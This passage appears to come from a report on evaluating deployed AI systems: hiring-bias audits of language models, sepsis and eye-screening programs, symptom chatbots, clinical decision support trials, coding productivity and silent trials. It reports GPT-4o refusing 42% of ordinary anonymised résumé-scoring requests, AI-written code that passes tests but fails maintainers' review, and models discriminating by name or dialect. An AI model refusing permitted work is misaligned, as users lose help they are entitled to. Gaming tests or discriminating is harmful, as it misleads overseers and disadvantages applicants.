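Other audits have found bias in the opposite direction. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that models preferred résumés with white-associated names in 85% of tests, and that the bias was most extreme against black men. But the method was different. According to Wilson, Sim and colleagues, who reused it in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), the models turned each job description and résumé into a list of numbers. The researchers then ranked the résumés by how closely their numbers matched the job's, without asking the models whom to interview.

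The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias has changed over time. Of the 13 models they audited that were released in 2024 or later, nine favoured black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues infer that developers' training first reversed the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality, but only one of the models they audited dates from 2023.

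That model also gives conflicting results in different tests. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points. But on JobFair, a 2024 benchmark built from real anonymous résumés, GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries covered, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026). So a model's age can't fully explain the direction of its bias.

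The direction of bias can depend on the question. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models from about 2023, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire the candidate, and what salary to offer. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less pay. The pay gap was under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries combined. An auditor who asked only about hiring would have reported a bias in favour of women and missed the lower pay.

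The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Advertisements written in "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, lowered the scores of female candidates. Language that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Wording that hinted at exclusion greatly lowered the scores of non-white candidates. An explicit label stating the candidate's group had the strongest effect, but real applications often lack one.

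Some audits find little or no bias. One of them, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job, using names associated with race, ethnicity and Indian castes. But when a model compared two résumés, its choice depended significantly on which one came first. If an audit always showed one group first, the auditors could mistake that effect for prejudice.

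#### A test in Japanese

Hoffstedde and colleagues asked whether the preference for women would appear in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial posts. They converted 60 American résumés from JobFair to the standard Japanese format and paired each one with 12 male and 12 female names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for a management job and a clerical or nursing job in each of two industries.

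Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. Relative to the spread of scores, the gap was largest for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear gap. Women even scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. Telling the models to ignore names and gender reduced the average gap only to 0.14, a change that chance could explain.

Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference. This was almost certain in advance, because the male and female versions of each résumé were identical apart from the name. Real men and women do not submit identical résumés, and Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which hobbies and references to languages introduced bias into anonymised résumés. Removing names also caused a practical problem, because GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

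#### What the training text can't tell

Models trained on prejudiced text do not always repeat the prejudice in their decisions. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model favoured black names by 3.0 points, while a larger Llama model from the same company showed no clear racial gap. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the same model could show a gap or none, depending on the request.

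After a model has learned from text, developers train it further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Several of these studies suggest that this later training overcorrects for the prejudice in the text. That would explain why so many gaps favour women and black candidates, but none of the audits described here isolates the cause. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after the later training, and companies rarely release both versions. An employer therefore has to measure the direction of the bias with the request and the model it will actually use.

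### Dialect and associations

A language model can treat a group well when the group is named but still discriminate against people who write in its dialect. Hofmann and co-authors tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without stating the writers' race, and asked what the writers were like. The models described the writers of African American English with more negative adjectives and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were also more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death.

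When asked directly about black people, the same models gave much more positive adjectives. Training on human preferences widened the contrast, because it improved the answers to direct questions but didn't change the reactions to dialect. The newest model in the experiment was GPT-4, from 2023. Karvonen and Marks's college test, which also didn't state race, found the opposite preference in models from 2024 and 2025. However, a college and a dialect are different signals, so the later result doesn't show that prejudice against the dialect has disappeared.

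*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai and co-authors, 2025) describes tests for something similar to implicit bias in people. The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test by having a model pair words with one of two groups and counting how often the pairings fitted a stereotype. In a second test, the model chose between two people in an everyday decision. Eight models that developers had trained to avoid open prejudice still produced stereotyped pairings about race, gender, religion and health.

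In a language model, "implicit" means only that two kinds of question get inconsistent answers. It is uncertain how much such associations matter for hiring. Roy and colleagues measure associations and selection separately because, they point out, many audits report which groups a model links with which occupations without showing that the links affect who gets selected. The dialect experiment and Bai and co-authors' second test go further than word pairings by asking for decisions, but the decisions are about invented people, and a company's real request would look different.

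### People who follow the advice

Employers often have a person make the final choice, hoping that person will catch the program's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues tested whether this works with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, with work histories that other volunteers had rated about equally good. Two of them were white and two were black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants who rejected the fifth had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, which revealed a preference.

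The participants made one set of choices alone and three with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set the recommendations themselves, some with the level of bias they had measured in real models and some with extreme bias. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that people chose mostly white candidates |
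|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favouring others | 26% | 25% |
| Always favouring white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always favouring others | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the bias in moderately biased advice almost exactly, but resisted a little when the bias was extreme. When the advice always favoured non-white candidates, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards those candidates.

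The experiment probably exaggerates how far people would follow bad advice. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so accepting a recommendation never meant choosing a worse person, and the system never recommended the unqualified one. Recruiters may object more often when they can see that the system has passed over the best applicant. Most of the participants were also not professional recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job as a result of their choices.

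Each participant also took an Implicit Association Test about race and social status. Those who took it before choosing were about 13 points more likely to pick candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The scores did not help predict people's choices, as sceptics of the test would expect. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

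#### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Real recruiters can do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a program suggested 100 candidates. The recruiter could look at the list and then search the database, or search without it. Names, photographs and gender were hidden.

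Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of men, so that 1 means equal treatment. If the recruiters had contacted the program's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the list and 0.85 for those who looked at it first. Among the suggested candidates, recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the program had ranked highest, with a ratio of 0.79. They corrected part of the program's bias, though they could not see which candidates were women.

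A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination, because the ratio also depends on which jobs employers advertised. If most of the vacancies were for electricians, recruiters would contact more men. But men were still over-represented within 85% of job categories. It is also unclear whether the list helped. Recruiters chose when to look at it, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the vacancies for which they looked at it may have differed from the others from the start.

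#### When the person adds the difference

People can also introduce a bias that the program didn't have. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment in which people chose from computer-generated lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but in others people's preferences were strong enough to bring it back.

Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges also adjust the advice they get. After Virginia began giving judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, the scores influenced sentences, but judges were systematically more lenient towards young defendants than the scores implied. The program rated young defendants as high risk because young people reoffend more often. The judges' leniency was a bias if the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, but many people think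 that a young offender is also less to blame.

This was a policy change rather than a randomised experiment, so other changes in the courts could have affected the results. Its advantage over a laboratory task is that the judges were sentencing real people.

### What identical applications leave out

A name-swap audit changes only the name on a résumé, so it isolates the effect of the name but misses the effects of other differences between real applicants. It can't detect a program that marks down part-time work or some other stand-in for sex or race, because that detail is the same in both versions of the résumé.

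Studies of real applicants can find such differences but have trouble explaining them. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) gave language models about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. GPT-4o gave scores at or above its median to 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of white candidates, 66% of black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. The Native American rate was 0.77 of the Asian rate, below the four-fifths ratio that American regulators use as a warning sign.

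The gap could come from bias in the model, from differences in the candidates' experience, or from both. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report that the company's own program was more accurate and that its results differed less between groups. They measured accuracy by whether employers had interviewed or hired the candidate, so a prediction that matches a prejudiced decision counts as correct, as it did with the biased appraisals.

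Audits of language models also measure only the model's recommendation. They do not track what happens to a candidate at interview, or count the people who stopped applying after several rejections. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large American firms use, must face class-action claims that its programs discriminated against black, female and older applicants. Swapping names on test résumés could help establish whether the software responds to a name, but finding out how many people lost a chance of a job requires examining real applications.

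## Studies of systems in use in clinics, homes and software teams

Researchers find out how a system performs in real use by comparing its output with patients' records, watching people work with it, or giving it to a random half of the staff and comparing their results with those of the other half.

### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

The Epic sepsis alarm that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off in April 2020 had been unreliable before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the alarm's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The table is calculated from the paper's counts.

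| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The program missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients, so staff would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alarm could have helped.

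The program's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5, so the program's advantage over guessing was at most half what Epic had claimed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned from these labels to follow doctors' suspicions, the weakness that Mirugwe described. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and ignored alarms that came after a clinician had acted.

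Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said Epic's analysis was not wrong and the two sides defined sepsis differently. Both the hospital and the definition therefore changed between Epic's figures and the study's 0.63, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed to the drop. Michigan was also only one hospital, and external validations of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

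#### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems that had all adjusted it this way. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time broadly confirming the 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

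The new version's accuracy still varied from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would catch fewer cases. At the cut-offs that catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly twice the proportion for the old version.

These figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour of a visit, before a blood count was available, because the program can't give reliable scores in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the program caught about 42% of Michigan's cases at the setting that nominally catches 60%.

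Doctors could see the new version's alarms during the study, which may have made that version look more accurate than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt doctors to order both. However, sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so this effect was probably small. The study was not designed to test whether the alarm saved lives.

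### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists when Google began testing a program there that detects diabetic eye disease. A nurse photographs the patient's eyes and the program grades the pictures, so the patient doesn't have to wait for a specialist elsewhere to read them. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the program.

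Many clinics lacked the lighting needed for clear photographs, and the program rejected pictures below a fixed standard of quality. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a later review, reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand were rejected. After a rejection, the clinic referred the patient to a specialist, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures. Others discouraged patients from taking part, because a rejected picture could mean a needless trip to a hospital. Slow internet connections also delayed results that patients were supposed to get on the spot.

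Refusing to grade a poor photograph is a sensible precaution, since a guess could miss a treatable disease. But in Thailand it meant that patients had to travel and nurses had to explain why. An accuracy test that includes only gradable pictures can't measure these burdens.

A larger study in the same national screening programme had much more favourable results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The deep learning system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, and retina specialists who read the same pictures detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

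The two studies are compatible because the program graded usable pictures well, but the clinics had trouble producing them. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues excluded patients if staff could not photograph their eyes, and specialists checked every picture as a safety measure, so the results don't show what would happen if the program worked alone. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable pictures or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

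The commentary *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* argues that asking how AI affects the delivery of care is more valuable than asking how accurate it is. It lists higher attendance at referral appointments among the supposed advantages of immediate results. There is reason to check this, because at the Indian health centre most of the referred patients whom researchers reached had not followed the advice.

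### Chatbots at home

People increasingly ask chatbots about their symptoms before they see a doctor. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

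The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
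| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

Participants who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. Participants who used a model were also no better than the control group at choosing the right action. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases on average, while participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

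#### Where the information went missing

Some of the loss occurred because the models received incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A doctor would normally keep asking questions until they understood the case.

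The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when it received more details. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The larger drop came between the conversation and the participant's final answer. On average, models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants had to choose among them without medical training. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions as a whole.

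Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well participants did with their help. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which would be cheaper for many developers than recruiting people. The simulated patients got better and less varied results than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted the human ones.

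#### Would newer models do better?

All three models date from 2024, and later models may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. A developer could also change the interface, for example by making the chatbot ask about a fixed list of symptoms before it gives an opinion. The participants were also acting out a script, whereas someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has a stronger reason to read the answer carefully.

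These objections limit how far the figures apply to today's products, but a higher exam score wouldn't resolve the study's main concern. The models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could add very little. An improvement would have to come from how the models and users talk to each other, and a developer who claims one needs to test it with people. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that current models are not ready for direct patient care.

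### Two systems that helped clinicians

The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026, provides some of the strongest evidence in favour of a medical AI system. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each X-ray for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk X-rays and two read the high-risk ones.

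The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them. This is a demanding test because a program could find more cancers at screening just by picking up harmless ones. The AI group had no more interval cancers than the other group. AI-supported screening also detected more of the cancers, with no more false alarms and much less reading for radiologists.

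#### A safety net in Nairobi

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. In 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to comment on a patient's case when the clinician clicked a button. Reviewers at Penda found no harmful advice in 100 cases, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

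*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda rebuilt its decision support tool. The new version used OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran automatically as the clinician filled in the patient's record, but the clinician still made every decision. It displayed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for advice that the clinician could open or ignore, and a red warning that the clinician had to acknowledge.

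Penda first had the tool check the record when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change. The team moved the check to when the clinician finished each part of the record. During the first month of real use, staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool had slowed down because so many people were using it at once. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

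Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran the tool in shadow mode for the other half, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious warnings unresolved as clinicians without it. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. After that, clinicians with the tool acted on many more of its warnings.

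The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common in the AI group, and treatment errors were 13% less common. By the paper's figures, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that about a third of visits without the tool contained such an error.

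OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the notes. The doctors judged only what clinicians had written down. If a warning prompts a clinician to record a symptom they had already asked about, the notes improve but the care may not. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% from the doctors' ratings. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

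#### The trial that followed

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI tool, and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

Those raw percentages are slightly better for the group without AI, but the researchers' adjusted estimate puts the odds of failure 23% lower in the AI group. The groups had very different mixes of clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, while at Pipeline 585 of 675 saw one without it. The adjusted estimate allows for such differences between clinics and between clinicians. It is still compatible with no effect, because its margin of error runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

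Outside experts again rated the AI group's notes better, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. They also reviewed 1,000 serious warnings and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Patients might have benefited more if clinicians had followed more of the good advice, but the trial can't show this.

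Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One such case among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers would barely change the average.

The language model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower in the AI group. The researchers did this calculation after seeing the results, and it leaves out the cost of building and running the rest of the system. They say their findings describe one model at one time, since newer versions may reason better.

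#### What the two had in common

Both MASAI and Penda kept clinicians in charge and fitted the program into their existing work, so busy staff did not have to remember to ask for help. Both also used the program to direct attention, so that radiologists spent more time on risky X-rays and clinical officers had to stop only for serious warnings. Penda adapted its instructions to Kenyan guidelines and to the tests its clinics could perform, whereas the Thai clinics had to meet a picture-quality standard that many could not reach.

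These choices probably helped, but neither trial compared the same program with and without them. The best evidence is Penda's experience before and after it rebuilt the tool and coached its staff. Even that is uncertain, because the model and the clinicians' familiarity with it changed over the same period.

### Software that passes its tests

Programmers can test AI-written code automatically, which is much quicker than waiting to see whether a patient recovers, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written code that had passed such tests. The maintainers would have rejected much of it for faults such as poor code quality. Passing the tests is a proxy label for being good enough to use, and a developer who optimises for it can end up with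 code that somebody else has to repair.

METR also measured whether AI saves programmers time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial with sixteen experienced developers, who worked on real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them time and afterwards still believed it had, so a survey alone would have wrongly suggested that AI sped them up.

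The result applies to experts working on familiar code with early-2025 tools. METR began a larger follow-up with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, but METR interpreted the new figures as a sign that AI had begun to save time. The effect was much weaker among newly recruited developers, and METR called the evidence "very weak".

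The follow-up had become hard to run because developers had grown used to AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do part of their work without it. Others joined but held back tasks that they wanted AI for. If those were the developers and tasks that AI helped most, the trial underestimated the benefit. Randomisation makes the tasks done with and without AI comparable, but it can't correct for tasks that developers never submitted.

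Even an accurate measure of one developer's speed would not show whether the company gains. *Vibe Coding* describes records that the software-analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams and published by May 2026. Individual developers were producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster. The records suggest that some of the work had moved from the people who write code to the people who check it. They don't prove that AI caused the extra bugs, because companies adopted it while much else was changing.

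### What each method can detect

A health ministry deciding whether to buy the Thai eye-screening program could begin by running it on photographs from its own clinics and comparing the grades with those of specialists. This retrospective validation is fairly cheap, and with several thousand photographs the ministry could compare accuracy between regions or age groups. It would also show whether the program had learned a shortcut that fails on the ministry's cameras. But if clinics had deleted blurred photographs, the test would leave out the kind of pictures that caused the most trouble in Thailand. The result would also depend on who decided the right answers, as it did for the sepsis alarm.

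Field observers in a few clinics can find problems that nobody had planned to measure, such as a room that is too bright or nurses who warn patients away, and can often see the cause. Observers at Penda found slow responses that extensive testing before release had missed. But the few clinics observed may be unusual, staff may behave differently while someone is watching, and observers can't tell how many patients would have done better without the program.

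A randomised trial could answer that last question by giving the program to half of the clinics, chosen at random. A difference in results too large for chance to explain would then probably be due to the program and the way staff use it. The trial alone would not show the reason for the result. If the program did no good, the ministry would need other evidence to tell whether the program had misread photographs or patients had missed their appointments.

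Trials also need many patients when the outcome is rare. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 94 of the 4,654 patients in the group without AI. By a rough calculation that ignores differences between clinics, the group with AI would have needed about 27 fewer failures (29%) for statisticians to rule out chance. The group without AI had 17 deaths and hospital admissions, and the group with AI would have needed about two thirds fewer. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on such events. By the time such a trial ended, the clinics would probably be using a different model.

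#### Famous failures are a selected sample

None of these studies can show how often AI systems fail in general, because researchers did not choose the systems at random. They examined Epic's alarm because hundreds of hospitals used it, and its poor results attracted attention. Suppose 100 hospitals each test a program, and it fails in ten of them. If five of those ten publish their results, but only nine of the other 90 do, the published failure rate is 36%, although the true rate is 10%.

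The selection can also favour successes. A company may pay for a study at a well-organised site and not report that staff at another site stopped using its product. Penda had digital records, regular audits and years of experience with simpler decision aids, so its results may be hard to repeat in a clinic that lacks them. But a clinic with lower standards has more errors to prevent, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more there.

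The published evidence is also thin. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of how clinical AI performs and is monitored after development, and included only eighteen. Few of these followed systems that were guiding care, and the evidence from live use came mostly from rich countries and radiology. The search left out company documents and unpublished reports, which may describe other failures and successes. To estimate how often such systems fail, researchers would need a list of every hospital that had installed one, and would have to check a random sample, including hospitals that had published nothing.

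## Testing on live data without acting on the results

A silent trial runs a program on live cases but hides its output. It is also called a silent evaluation, shadow trial or shadow evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). OpenAI has tried something similar with chatbots by replaying past conversations through a model it has not yet released.

### How a silent trial works

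1. Engineers connect the finished program to the hospital's live records or scanners, so that it receives each case when it would in real use.
2. The program makes its prediction, and the software stores it where the clinicians can't see it.
3. The clinicians treat the patient as usual.
4. Once the outcome is known, researchers match it with the stored prediction.
5. They work out the error rates, overall and for separate groups of patients, and decide whether to repair the program, drop it or go on to a trial in which clinicians see its output.

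A live trial prevents a model from using facts that nobody would have had at the moment of prediction, which can happen in a test on old records. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, ran twelve models silently at Stanford's hospitals for five weeks in early 2023. Each model ran when a clinician signed the order for a blood test, and predicted whether the result would be abnormal. All twelve had a lower AUC on live patients than on past ones. The drops ranged from 0.01 for calcium, which could be chance, to 0.08 for sodium, and averaged about 0.05.

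Corbin and colleagues suggest that the patients may have changed, that some facts in the research database weren't yet available in the live record, and that the translation between the two databases was imperfect. Cloud computing for the whole trial cost less than $300, but the staff who set it up cost far more.

Hiding the predictions also preserves the outcomes researchers need to score a model. The Stanford models were meant to help doctors skip tests with predictable results. If doctors had seen the predictions and skipped those tests, researchers could have scored the models only on the harder cases. This is known as the selective labels problem, and here the models' own predictions would have caused the missing results.

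### A file format in Toronto

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. It goes away in some infants, but others need surgery. To find out which infants need it, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months, often for years, and may add an invasive test with a catheter and a radioactive tracer. A team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children trained a program to predict from the ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when the team tried the program on new patients.

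On held-back scans from the original data, the program had an AUC of 0.90. Between August and December 2020, researchers ran it on 523 new kidney scans without telling the clinical team the results. The program now flagged every kidney, so its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, while its sensitivity rose to 100%. Anyone who saw only the sensitivity would have thought the program had improved.

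The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. The table shows what happened when the team tried to correct for each.

| Version of the program | Scans it was tested on | AUC |
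|---|---|---|
| Original | Held back from the old data | 0.90 |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 |
| Age and side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 |
| New scans converted to the old file format | First silent trial | 0.84 |
| File format, age and side | First silent trial | 0.85 |
| Retrained on old and new scans, images only | Second silent trial | 0.92 |
| Retrained on old and new scans, with age and side | Second silent trial | 0.91 |

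The old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before the program read them fixed nearly all of the problem. The differences in age and side were statistically significant, but correcting for them barely helped. So a hospital that compares its patients with the training data and stops once it finds a difference may miss the one that is causing the errors.

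The 0.84 is inflated because the team tried several repairs on the same scans and kept the one that worked. The second silent trial, on 711 further scans, was a fairer test. There, the version that used age and side correctly cleared only 54% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. With 75 obstructed kidneys among the 711, about 80% of its flags would be wrong. The team had accepted more false alarms so that it would miss few infants who needed surgery.

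Kwong and colleagues also checked the program by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found a sensitivity above 90% wherever they could calculate it. This is weak evidence that the program works well for girls, because only six of the 75 obstructed scans were from girls. A program that caught 70% of obstructed kidneys in girls would still catch all six about one time in eight. The label is also an imperfect measure of obstruction, because it records whether the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

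### Choosing the settings in Manchester

A silent trial can help a hospital set up a program as well as test it. Annalise's chest X-ray program looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, but cancer is not one of them. A hospital that wants the program to move X-rays showing likely lung cancer to the front of the radiologists' queue must choose which abnormalities will move an X-ray forward.

In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran the program in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester in June and July 2024, on 13,802 X-rays ordered by family doctors. They also ran it on 1,282 older X-rays from people with confirmed lung cancer, and compared three lists of abnormalities.

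| Abnormalities on the list | Known cancers flagged | Family doctors' X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18, the most strongly linked with cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32, chosen after review by clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41, all that might deserve priority | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The last column comes from the shadow run and shows how much of a radiology department's queue each list would move forward. The department can measure this without knowing any diagnoses, because it only has to count flags.

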